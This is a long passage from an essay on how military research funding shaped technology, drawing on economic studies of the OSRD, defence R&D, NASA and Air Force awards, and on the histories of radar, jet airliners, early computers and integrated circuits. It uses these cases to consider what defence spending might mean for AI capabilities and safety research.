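A one-year response is weak evidence of how a technology will develop over decades. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) covers a much longer period, beginning with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid American universities and companies to solve military problems during the Second World War. The OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, according to *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

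Gross and Sampat used archives to match these contracts to the resulting patents. They compared technologies that the OSRD had funded heavily with those it hadn't, and American patents with foreign ones. By 1970, American patenting in the heavily funded technologies was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. Wartime damage in Europe could explain a general American lead, but wouldn't obviously explain why American inventors had shifted toward the technologies that the OSRD paid for.

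They also compared American counties. Their main example is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a large radar laboratory. The county's annual patenting roughly doubled during the war, fell back to its old level afterwards, and then began to grow while other Massachusetts counties stayed fairly flat. Funded counties across the country followed a similar path. A doubling of a county's OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60% to 65% more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

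The OSRD tended to fund places with good laboratories, which might have flourished anyway. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Gross answered that these places were more inventive than others before the war but weren't pulling further ahead. That is a reasonable answer, but it can't rule out that something else would have favoured them after 1945. Most of the later growth happened in counties that already had many patents in the relevant fields, so the contracts seem to have enlarged existing centres of technology more than they created new ones.

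The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, and Gross and Sampat conclude that wartime funding permanently moved American invention toward the technologies it supported. This is probably the strongest statistical evidence that an army can change what a country's inventors work on long after it stops paying them. But the evidence comes from one episode, perhaps the largest sudden increase in federal research spending in US history, and much of the money went into fields that were nearly new. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2020), Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from the war.

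### Defence research against civilian research

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, are less encouraging about defence. They collected every change in research funding that Congress made for five large agencies between 1947 and 2019. For the 257 biggest changes, they used budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to work out the reasons. They excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages, and traced what happened to the country over the 15 years after each of the others.

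Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when new funding for civilian research raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1%, business productivity was about 0.2% higher after 8 to 15 years. They put the return on civilian research at 140% to 210%, far above their figures for roads and other public works. After a rise in defence research, productivity went up for a few years and then gradually fell back, and they found no evidence of a lasting gain.

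They also tracked private research. For each extra dollar in the stock of defence research, the stock of private research was up to 85 cents higher after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Defence spending therefore first drew in private research and later appeared to displace it, although some firms may simply have cut their research as government spending on defence research fell back from its initial rise. After a rise in civilian research, private research increased by at most 20 cents per dollar.

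Fieldhouse and Mertens give two main reasons for the difference in productivity. The government often classifies military research, which keeps other firms from using it. Defence money also goes mostly to the later stages of a project. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar paid for development, whereas up to 52 cents of each civilian dollar paid for basic and applied research, which others can use more widely.

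Another possible explanation is that the defence estimates are noisy. Fieldhouse and Mertens call their estimate of the return on defence research inconclusive and say that the benefits of such research may take longer than 15 years to appear. They also find that when defence research rose, the stock of civilian research rose too, by up to 93 cents for each dollar of defence research. If civilian research is as productive as they find, this increase alone should have produced some gain. The lack of one suggests that the method does not reliably detect the effects of defence budgets, so the result does not prove that defence research has no lasting benefit.

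### Lessons from the space race

The American space programme is a useful comparison because a civilian agency ran it for largely geopolitical reasons. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimated how its contracts affected manufacturing. NASA wanted to win the space race, so it may have hired firms that were about to grow anyway. To avoid counting that growth as an effect of the contracts, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify what a country needed to get into space. They then searched American patents to find which places and industries had been doing that kind of work before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

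Industries in those places grew quickly once the money arrived. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put the growth at 35% to 50% in employment, output and capital. But other industries in the same county didn't benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The firms grew without becoming much more productive, and the results were no better by 1992, when the data end.

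Kantor's explanation is that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. If that is right, a military programme that adapts an existing AI model to a new weapon should also produce few wider benefits, however well it works for the army.

Fieldhouse and Mertens disagree about NASA, though. They found that productivity across American business rose about as much after increases in NASA's funding as after increases in civilian research funding in general. Because they measure the whole economy, they can detect benefits that spread too widely for a comparison of counties to find, but their estimates can also include the effects of anything else that happened to the economy in the years after a funding increase. Neither approach is clearly better, since Kantor and Whalley are more convincing about what happened to the contractors, while Fieldhouse and Mertens at least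 try to measure the effects on everyone else.

### Letting firms choose the problem

How a military asks for research also matters. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied a US Air Force programme of research awards for small firms in *Opening up Military Innovation*. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for very specific things, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

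Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the available money determined the score a firm needed to win. Howell and colleagues compared firms just above the cutoff with those just below it, which were probably similar except that one group got the award. Their main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before. They followed these firms until early 2023.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
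|---|---|---|
| Later Pentagon contract outside the programme | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 percentage points |
| At least one new patent | about 11% | +8.9 percentage points |

Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though they were worth about $150,000 each, compared with about $50,000 for open awards. They did make a firm more likely to win further awards from the same kind of programme. Policymakers dislike this pattern because some firms live off small research awards without ever producing anything the armed forces or other customers buy.

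Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, but better applicants don't seem to fully explain the benefits of open awards. Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues think open awards let firms show the military something it didn't know it could use, with the prospect of much larger contracts afterwards. Anduril, a defence startup, got its first government contract this way in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

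This is a problem for anyone who wants military money to pay for AI safety. The most successful competitions let firms adapt what they were already developing for private customers, and most of that work will be on capabilities. A ministry that wants a test for whether a target recogniser has learned to look for trenches would naturally write a specific request, the approach that worked badly in the Air Force. A middle course, such as an open competition limited to finding hidden flaws in neural networks, might work better. The study didn't test one, but its results for less specific topics make the idea look promising.

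### The cost of secrecy

None of the Air Force awards in that programme were secret, but armed forces classify much of their other work. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by Gross, measures how secrecy affects invention. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of the orders at once when the war ended, which makes the episode unusually easy to study.

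Firms that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields and were still avoiding those fields in 1960, long after the orders ended. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to sell and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. It did keep sensitive technology out of public view, as the government had intended.

In an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. An invention from 1945 would usually have been secret for months and one from 1940 for years, so the gap is a rough measure of how much several extra years of secrecy reduced citations. It probably understates the full effect of secrecy, since both groups were secret for some time.

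Secrecy limits the spread of safety research as well as capabilities. If a military laboratory finds that a widely used training method leaves a dangerous flaw and classifies the finding, civilian developers will keep using the method. The laboratory may have good reason for secrecy, because an enemy could exploit the flaw. But civilians then gain nothing from the safety spending, though they may still benefit from the programme's capabilities research if that was open.

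### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Years covered | Spending | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | 1980–2015 | Government research money for firms, with defence as the instrument | Private research a year later | Clear rise |
| Gross and Sampat | 1940s to 1970s | Applied wartime research | Patents and jobs | Large, lasting rise |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | 1948–2021 | US defence research | Productivity over 15 years | No lasting gain found |
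| Kantor and Whalley | 1947–1992 | Space contracts | Manufacturing growth | Growth mainly among contractors |
| Howell and colleagues | 2017–2023 | Small Air Force awards | Contracts, investment and patents | Rise for open awards only |

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Moretti and colleagues measure private research one year after the public money arrives. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find a rise in the first few years, but they report a later reversal. Defence spending would therefore look like a success after five years, but might not after fifteen.

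A study's findings also depend on which outcome it measures. A firm can hire more researchers or file more patents soon after winning a contract, but inventions take much longer to make the economy more productive, and many never do. Patents in one field can also increase without the whole economy becoming more inventive. American inventors could have filed many more radar patents after the war, for example, but some of them might otherwise have invented something else.

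The kind of work funded probably explains most of the rest. The OSRD paid for radar research when microwave radar was new and much was left to discover. Apollo was an enormous feat of engineering but, by Kantor's account, added little new knowledge. Today's military AI includes both kinds of work. A grant to study how neural networks represent shapes somewhat resembles the wartime contracts, while paying a company to connect an existing language model to a logistics database is more like Apollo. The 2025 defence budget had far more money for upgrading existing systems than for basic research, so its wider effects may well be closer to those found in the studies with disappointing results.

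### What patents and productivity leave out

Patent counts and productivity figures do not measure safety. A patent on a target-recognition system with twice the range counts the same as a patent on a fail-safe that stops a weapon from firing, and a researcher who discovers that a system has learned the wrong thing may have nothing to patent. Productivity figures capture some reliability engineering, because a factory whose machines break down less often produces more. They do not capture harm to people outside the factory or show whether an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended.

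These studies can therefore show how much research military money generates and which technologies it favours, but not how that research divides between capabilities and safety. If an extra $10 million from a defence ministry attracts $5 million from industry, the economists' data would look the same whether the $15 million went to longer range or better testing.

The closest thing to evidence on that division comes from green technology, another field whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) studied patents on technologies for limiting or adapting to climate change. When a country's military spending suddenly rose, these patents fell by 10% that year and stayed down the next year before recovering, even though innovation overall increased. The paper suggests that green research suffers because it has few links with military research. But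 in a smaller group of countries, innovation overall seemed to fall, so the evidence that military spending displaces green research in particular is fairly weak.

This kind of squeeze would probably reduce AI safety research more than reliability engineering, which armies have their own reasons to fund. Economists could test this by counting AI safety papers by topic before and after large increases in defence budgets.

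## Radar and aircraft: what wartime and Cold War orders changed

Inventors had the basic ideas for radar and jet aircraft before any armed force wanted them, and military money then turned those ideas into working equipment much sooner than civilian customers probably would have. That comparison is a guess, but the histories of both technologies are detailed enough to make it a reasonable one. Economists can also count the patents that followed a wartime contract, but the count doesn't show whether someone would have made the same inventions a few years later anyway.

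### Radar before the war

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that detected ships this way to prevent collisions in fog. Naval authorities weren't interested until the 1930s, when air forces worried about bombers also became interested. Between 1934 and 1939, eight countries secretly developed radar that measured distance by timing short pulses. Not all of the early money was military, since the German company Telefunken began its radar project in 1935 with its own funds.

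By 1939 Britain had a chain of coastal stations that could detect high-flying aircraft about 150 miles away, according to *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron* (Redhead, 2001). The stations used waves 10 to 13 metres long. For radar carried by night fighters, engineers wanted waves of about 10 centimetres, which a small antenna could focus into a narrow beam. Longer waves spread out and hit the ground, and beyond a certain range the ground's echo drowned out the target's. But British engineers had no transmitter powerful enough at 10 centimetres.

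The cavity magnetron solved this problem. It is a vacuum tube that produces strong microwaves by using a magnetic field to make electrons circle past a ring of hollows in a copper block. John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham working under a contract from the British Admiralty, first ran theirs on 21 February 1940. It produced 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres.

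They weren't the first to build one, though they almost certainly didn't know that. Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen (2013), in *The Cavity Magnetron*, trace the device back to Albert Hull at General Electric, who around 1917 was looking for a radio tube that would get around a rival's patent. The company then decided to buy the patent, and the magnetron became a laboratory curiosity. Company researchers in France, the Netherlands and Britain improved it in the 1930s. Two Soviet engineers got about 300 watts from a four-cavity version in 1936 and 1937, and by 1939 the Japan Radio Company, working with the Japanese navy, had 500 watts from an eight-cavity one.

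The cavity magnetron would have been invented anyway, and arguably had been twice before Randall and Boot switched theirs on. But Redhead finds no sign that the Soviet Union used its version in any radar. In 1941 Japan built a prototype very similar to the first British production models, but lacked the magnet material and the factories to make many.

### From one tube to a million

Britain was also short of factories, so in August 1940 the scientist Henry Tizard led a mission to offer the United States and Canada British military secrets in return for help with technology and production. The most valuable item it brought was a magnetron made by the General Electric Company in London (separate from the American firm). Engineers there had borrowed an idea from a French company, whose researcher brought them a tube with a better cathode two days before Germany invaded France.

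The British showed the magnetron to American scientists on 19 September. Alfred Loomis, who chaired the American committee on microwaves, told the secretary of war that the device put the country two years ahead of where it had been. By 2 December, Bell Telephone Laboratories had delivered five copies to a new laboratory at MIT. Its founders named it the Radiation Laboratory so outsiders would think it worked on nuclear physics.

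The laboratory started in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, months before MIT had a final contract, and was testing radar on a campus roof by January. It grew to nearly 4,000 employees. At its peak it spent close to $4 million a month, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a successor that inherited some of its staff and methods. MIT received $106.8 million in contracts from the wartime research office, and 94% of that money went to radar.

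The orders were much larger than the research budget. Industry produced about $1.5 billion of radar to the laboratory's designs, or roughly $15 for every dollar of research. In total, American forces bought more than $3 billion of radar, plus $300 million of equipment to jam enemy radar. By the end of the war, companies in the United States and Canada had made well over a million magnetrons. Germany learned of the magnetron only in February 1943, when a British bomber crashed near Rotterdam. The charge meant to destroy the bomber's radar failed to go off, and German engineers quickly copied the magnetron.

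After the war, ships, airports and weather forecasters adopted radar, and most kitchens in rich countries now have a magnetron in the microwave oven. The Radiation Laboratory helped by publishing its discoveries in 28 volumes, which electronics engineers used for years. The laboratory had also worked on safety. The physicist Luis Alvarez wanted ground controllers to use radar to talk pilots down in bad weather. His first tests failed because the radar sometimes locked onto the aircraft's reflection and showed the aircraft below the runway. A shorter wavelength and narrower beams fixed this, and crews made more than 2,000 blind landings with early versions of the system. Airports were still using the method at the end of the century. This fits the theory that armies readily fund safety work when their own people are in danger.

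The military hastened microwave radar by years, since no airline or shipping company of the 1930s would have spent $100 million on researching it. But it didn't produce the basic idea of radar or, probably, the cavity magnetron. Loomis's figure of two years is a fair estimate of the time the British gift saved the Americans, but it doesn't measure how long microwave radar would have taken in peacetime.

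The military's clearest effect was on who knew how to build the equipment and where they worked. In the interview with the American Economic Association, Gross points out that most existing expertise in radio engineering was in industry, but the main work went to a new organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The area's long rise in patenting after the war suggests this choice mattered.

### How the wartime office worked

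The Radiation Laboratory was the largest project of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime research office. The engineer Vannevar Bush took a one-page proposal for its predecessor to President Roosevelt in June 1940, and the OSRD followed a year later. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first financial year to $142.5 million in the third. According to Gross and Sampat, the office spent more than $536 million in total on over 2,500 contracts, a higher count than in their earlier work.

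Before the war, the federal government had paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. The OSRD therefore had to invent a contract for outside research. The contract specified a problem and a due date for the final report, but let the researchers choose the method. It typically ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that the office would extend it if the work went well. Researchers often started work with only a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

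The office paid for research without attaching a bonus to any one result, which is close to what the multitask model recommends for work whose quality is hard to measure. This worked partly because the researchers had friends and relatives in the war and badly wanted to succeed. But several companies refused to sign when the government claimed the right to decide who would own their inventions, so the office let most companies keep their patents in return for a free licence to use them for defence. It usually kept ownership for the government at places like MIT, where it was paying for an entire laboratory.

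When nobody knew which approach would work, the OSRD funded several. In May 1942 it was backing five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, and it dropped two of them the following year. It didn't need to do this for radar, because the magnetron had settled the main question and engineers could improve one design after another. Besides costing more money, overlapping projects could cause delays. The office supported both natural and synthetic penicillin. The synthetic programme failed during the war, but drug companies were reportedly slow to build factories for the natural kind because a synthetic version might have made them worthless.

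The office kept researchers close to the people who would use their work. Bush recalled that most worthwhile programmes began in the sections where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. The Radiation Laboratory's director wrote that the laboratory also tried to foresee what the forces would need, and often had to work hard to persuade them to adopt the result.

Early field trials went badly when soldiers ran them alone. They designed their own tests, misused the devices or drew the wrong conclusions, so the OSRD began sending scientists to the front. According to Gross and Sampat, the scientists were there partly to stop troops from giving up on a device because it was faulty or badly set up the first time, and partly to stop them from using it for jobs it couldn't do. Even so, unreliable electronics remained a serious problem for the armed forces. A modern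 army with a new target recogniser needs both kinds of help, and preventing misuse is the kind that protects bystanders.

Gross and Sampat think the OSRD model suits an acute crisis that raises many urgent problems at once. Their main modern example is COVID-19. They argue that the American government concentrated on vaccines and could have done more about treatments, testing and hospital practice. They think the model fits climate change less well. Climate change also requires many technologies, but the users are mostly private firms and households around the world, and no single customer can tell researchers what is needed. The OSRD could draw on dozens of universities and hundreds of firms, whereas the United States now has nearly 300 active research universities and thousands of capable firms, which makes central direction harder and perhaps less necessary.

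### Jet engines and airliners

Jet engines also began without much military help. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on one in 1930. The Air Ministry saw no use for it, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee. Private investors backed the company that ran his first engine in 1937. In Germany, Hans von Ohain developed a similar engine for the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, who paid for the work himself. Heinkel's firm flew the first jet aircraft in August 1939, a few days before the war began.

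From then on, governments at war paid for most of the development, and both Britain and Germany had jet fighters in service by 1944. No airline would have wanted their engines, because they burned a lot of fuel and the main German model lasted only about 25 hours. Air forces still bought them because speed in combat was worth almost any price. A military customer probably helps a new technology most by buying the bad early versions, because engineers learn from building them.

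Airliners came next, and four of the earliest had quite different connections with the military.

| Airliner | First passenger service | Closest military relative | Source of the engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet (Britain) | 1952 | None | A type also used in fighters |
| Tupolev Tu-104 (Soviet Union) | 1956 | Tu-16 bomber | The bomber |
| Boeing 707 (United States) | 1958 | KC-135 tanker | A type developed for bombers |
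| Douglas DC-8 (United States) | 1959 | None | The same type as the 707 |

In 1952 Boeing decided to spend about $16 million of its own money on a prototype that could become either an airliner or a tanker for refueling bombers in the air. It flew in July 1954. The US Air Force ordered 29 tankers the next month and eventually bought more than 700. The tanker orders gave Boeing experience, income and a trained workforce, and the Air Force let the company build airliners in a government-owned plant. But the two aircraft soon differed because airlines wanted a wider cabin than the tanker's, and Boeing had to pay for a new fuselage.

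American jet airliners would very likely have come without the tanker, though plausibly a few years later. The British had already built a jet airliner, and Douglas, which had no tanker order, put the DC-8 into service less than a year after Boeing's airliner. But Douglas was partly responding to Boeing, so without the tanker both companies might have waited longer.

The engines in all four airliners, however, relied on technology that air forces had paid to develop. Without military orders, airlines would probably have flown propeller planes for much longer.

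Military flying also made the engines more dependable, because crews had used them for many hours before the first American passengers boarded, but it did much less to make the cabin safe. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, and investigators in Farnborough put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until it cracked. The cause was metal fatigue, which builds up over many pressurised flights. Fighters and bombers flew less often than airliners, so military service gave little warning of it. The rest of the industry learned about it from a civilian disaster and a public investigation.

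From the 1960s, military and civilian aircraft became less alike. Air forces wanted supersonic fighters and later aircraft that radar couldn't easily detect, while airlines wanted cheap seats and quiet engines. Their needs overlapped longest in big, slow transports. In 1965 the US Air Force held a contest to build a huge cargo aircraft, the C-5, and General Electric later adapted the C-5's engine for airliners. Boeing lost the contest and built the 747, a largely new design, for airlines. By 2011 the direction of borrowing had partly reversed, and the Air Force chose as its next tanker a version of the Boeing 767, which had carried passengers since 1982.

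### Does it take a war?

The economist Vernon Ruttan made the broadest case for military influence in his 2006 book *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* He studied general-purpose technologies, which spread through many industries and keep improving as they do. He examined six groups: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and space technology. He argued that all of them would have developed more slowly without military and defence-related purchases, and that some would have developed much more slowly or not at all.

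In Ruttan's account, the threat of war makes governments willing to keep funding costly, immature technology. Private investors usually won't pay for decades of work with an uncertain return, and legislatures rarely will for civilian purposes. He ended by asking whether the United States would need another major war, or the threat of one, to develop technologies on this scale again. He also asked whether defence procurement could still play its old role after the changes in the American economy.

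The histories of radar and jets mostly support Ruttan's claim that military demand sped up development. They give less support to any claim that these technologies would not exist without war. All six groups of technologies he studied were also successes, and a fair test would need to include military technologies that absorbed as much money and failed. Faster development also does not necessarily mean a net gain, because the same scientists and engineers could have worked on something else.

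Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, argued in *The Permanent War Economy* (1974) and other books that military work took engineers and capital away from American industry for decades. This was his main complaint, but he also thought the work harmed the firms that did it, because contractors whose costs the government would cover had little reason to make things cheaply and lost the ability to do so. The historian David Noble gave a related example in *Forces of Production* (1984). The Air Force paid for the development of computer-controlled machine tools that could cut complicated aircraft parts, and Noble argued that this produced expensive equipment poorly suited to ordinary workshops.

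Military research can divert a large share of a country's scientific talent. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD research involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. The office was also asking companies to take their best people off their own projects. We can't know what those physicists would otherwise have discovered. Gross and Sampat's *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021) treats this kind of disruption as one of four main trade-offs in crisis research.

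Still, most of the Radiation Laboratory's staff went back to universities with new skills when it closed at the end of 1945. Melman objected to a permanent arrangement in which the engineers never go back. He was right that engineers working on military projects can't do civilian work at the same time, which admirers of military research tend to leave out. He was less convincing when he blamed military spending for America's industrial decline, because Japan and West Germany had other reasons to grow quickly after 1945, and American firms stayed ahead in aircraft and computers while taking plenty of military money. The statistical evidence is also mixed, with private research rising soon after defence research does and, in one study, falling later.

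### How far AI resembles radar

AI today resembles wartime radar in some ways. Governments again believe that a rival may get there first, and the Pentagon's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk would have been familiar in 1940. Skilled people are again scarce. The technology is also dual-use, meaning that it has both military and civilian uses. The kind of tube that helped guide bombers now heats food in microwave ovens, and the same language model can plan a supply convoy or a holiday.

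Frontier AI differs from wartime radar mainly in who pays for it. In 1940, only the armed forces were going to buy $1.5 billion of microwave radar, whereas frontier AI models already have many civilian customers. A defense ministry that buys a modified chatbot today is in roughly the same position as the Air Force when it bought a modified 767. It can ask for changes, but its orders didn't create the basic product.

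Physicists understood radio waves well before they built the Radiation Laboratory, and tests could easily show when a radar set had missed an aircraft, whereas researchers still struggle to tell what a neural network has learned. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped to run the OSRD, thought that basic research should be done before a crisis, and that in an emergency scientists had to use what they already knew. If defence ministries treat AI as an emergency, they will probably do the same, which would favour capabilities, where engineers already have methods that work, over safety, where so much of the research is still basic. But the OSRD did make an exception for nuclear fission, which it funded early because the possible payoff was so large, and a ministry could do the same for safety if it thought the stakes were high enough.

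## Computers, microchips and early AI: the military as first customer

Armed forces influenced early computers more than they influenced aircraft, because for some years they were almost the only buyers. In the 1950s the US government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money in the field, mostly for Cold War defence, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing. By the end of the century the armed forces were a minor customer for chips and computers that companies had designed for other buyers.

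### ENIAC and Whirlwind

During the Second World War the US Army needed firing tables, which told gunners how to aim each kind of shell, and people with desk calculators couldn't produce them fast enough. The Army paid the University of Pennsylvania almost $490,000 to build ENIAC, the first American general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC wasn't ready until late 1945, after the war had ended, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Its two main designers soon left the university to start a company. Two of the first three machines the company agreed to sell, called Univacs, were for the Air Force, and the other was for the Census Bureau, a civilian agency.

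Whirlwind began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer in charge of the computer, decided in 1946 that it had to be digital, and he gradually turned it into a general-purpose machine that responded to events in real time. He had planned to spend $875,000 over two years. By 1949 the project was using nearly 65% of the Navy's budget for mathematics research, and the Navy decided to cut Whirlwind's yearly funding from $1.15 million to $250,000.

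The Air Force rescued the project. The Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb, and George Valley, an MIT physicist who advised the Air Force, realised that Whirlwind could combine reports from many radars and track incoming bombers. In the end the Navy spent about $3.6 million and the Air Force $13.8 million.

The most valuable result was a new kind of memory. Whirlwind's first memory stored data as electric charge in tubes that were expensive and often failed. Forrester replaced them with tiny magnetic rings, each holding a single 0 or 1. This core memory was faster and more dependable. Within five years it had replaced every other kind of computer memory, and it remained the standard until 1973. MIT earned $25 million in royalties from sales outside the government, more than the two services had spent on Whirlwind.

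### What SAGE left behind

The SAGE air-defence system grew out of Whirlwind. Between 1958 and 1963 the Air Force opened 23 centres, at a total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. Each had two computers, with one on standby in case the other failed. SAGE worked, but it was out of date by the time the last centre opened, because the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles.

SAGE did far more for the computer industry. IBM built 56 machines for it and earned over $500 million from them. According to Douglas Noble, in *IBM Research Center*, more than half of the company's revenue from electronic data processing in the 1950s came from the Air Force. IBM then used what it had learned to build SABRE, an airline reservation system, which it was selling by 1964.

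SAGE also needed more programmers than the country had. The Systems Development Corporation, a non-profit company that wrote much of the software, had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. The company deliberately let them leave and didn't match higher offers. SAGE probably raised programmers' pay at first, as Goolsbee would have expected, but within a few years it had made programmers less scarce.

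Some of the influence came through specifications. In 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore asked for a computer so fast that bidders had to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, which advanced the whole industry.

Still, $8 billion is a lot to spend on training and ideas. The National Research Council also points out that firms had to spend heavily on development, factories and marketing before they could sell what federal research had produced. Telephone networks developed differently. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, did most of its research for civilian purposes, and in 1962 it installed the first commercial digital transmission system. Military money was therefore not the only way to get digital technology, though AT&T's regulated monopoly gave it a guaranteed income that ordinary companies don't have.

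### The transistor came from a telephone company

The transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier, is the best evidence that modern electronics did not need the military. AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories invented it in late 1947. The laboratories' director had started a basic research programme in the 1930s, hoping to replace the huge numbers of relays and amplifiers that long-distance calls would otherwise require.

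The military was funding similar research elsewhere, though. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, describes a rival group at Purdue University that studied the same materials, first for the wartime Radiation Laboratory and then for the Army. When Bell's researchers privately showed the transistor to military scientists in June 1948, William Shockley, one of its inventors, anxiously asked an Army official whether the Purdue group had already found the effect and the military had made it secret. The official said the group hadn't found it but was probably only six months away. Bell had invented the transistor by 1947 without an Army contract for it, but if the official was right, the Purdue group would have invented it by about the end of 1948 anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing*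 says that wartime funding gave essential support to the invention of semiconductors. This seems too strong for Bell's transistor, but fair for the knowledge of materials behind it.

Bell's managers feared that the Pentagon would classify the transistor. Instead, the armed services paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the papers from a 1951 conference on it, and by 1953 the Pentagon was paying for trial production lines at five companies. A government lawsuit against AT&T's monopoly probably mattered as much. AT&T settled in 1956 by agreeing to license its transistor patents cheaply to anyone, so new firms could compete for military orders.

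### How missile orders made chips cheap

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and their wiring on one piece of material. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented it separately in 1958 and 1959. The military paid for little of Kilby's work. Mowery thinks the prospect of big military orders led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on something the armed forces would want. The Air Force did pay for most of the company's first chip factory, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*.

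Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced. Banks had no reason to buy them, but missile designers would pay far more to save weight and power. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes a demonstration computer for the Air Force in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 separate components. In late 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract for 13 custom circuits for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. NASA was buying chips for Apollo's guidance computer, but by 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer, according to the Computer History Museum. Minuteman's contractor bought $16 million of chips that year, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), or about a fifth of the industry's sales.

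The sales figures below come from *The Integrated Circuit*, in the online History of Computer Communications. The prices come from *International Diffusion of Technology*, a 1971 book by the economist John Tilton. Dividing sales by price gives a rough estimate of the number of chips sold.

| Year | Total sales | Government share | Average price | Chips sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 | 80,000 |
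| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 | 510,000 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 | 2.2 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 | 9.5 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 | 29 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 | 69 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 | 134 million |

The government share includes NASA and other civilian agencies, so the military share was lower. Electronics World put military sales at about 65% for 1964.

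Chips became cheaper mainly because factories got better at making them. A factory makes many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon, and at first most of them don't work. Suppose a disc costs $100 to process and holds 100 chips. If only 5 of them work, each good chip costs $20, but if 50 work, each costs $2. Engineers raise that number by making one disc after another and tracing the faults. Tilton estimated that production costs fell by 20% to 30% every time the total number of chips ever made doubled. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction *d*, then after *n* doublings the cost is:

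starting cost × (1 − *d*)ⁿ

The prices in the table fit this rule well. Between the end of 1962 and the end of 1968, the total number of chips ever made doubled between 11 and 12 times, and the average price fell by about 23% per doubling.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much the government's orders lowered prices. If the government paid average prices, it had bought about 9.3 million of the 12.3 million chips sold by the end of 1965. Without those orders, total sales would have been two doublings lower, and a chip would have cost about $14 that year instead of $8.33. By 1968 the difference would have been only about 55 cents. But this assumes that businesses would have bought just as many chips without the government, and in 1962 they bought none. The price could fall to $2 only after someone had bought chips at $50. Without missiles and Moon rockets, low prices would probably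 have come a few years later.

Business customers benefited quickly because they could use almost the same product. In 1964 Fairchild was selling cheaper "industrial" chips that differed from the military ones only in the temperatures they could withstand, according to the trade magazine Electronics (1964). The first commercial computer that used chips shipped the same year.

Military orders also did more than research contracts to bring in new firms. Mowery reports that in 1959 new companies received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales. The military also cared a great deal about reliability, and the Minuteman missile programme paid for a large effort to improve its components.

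### Who paid for the first AI research

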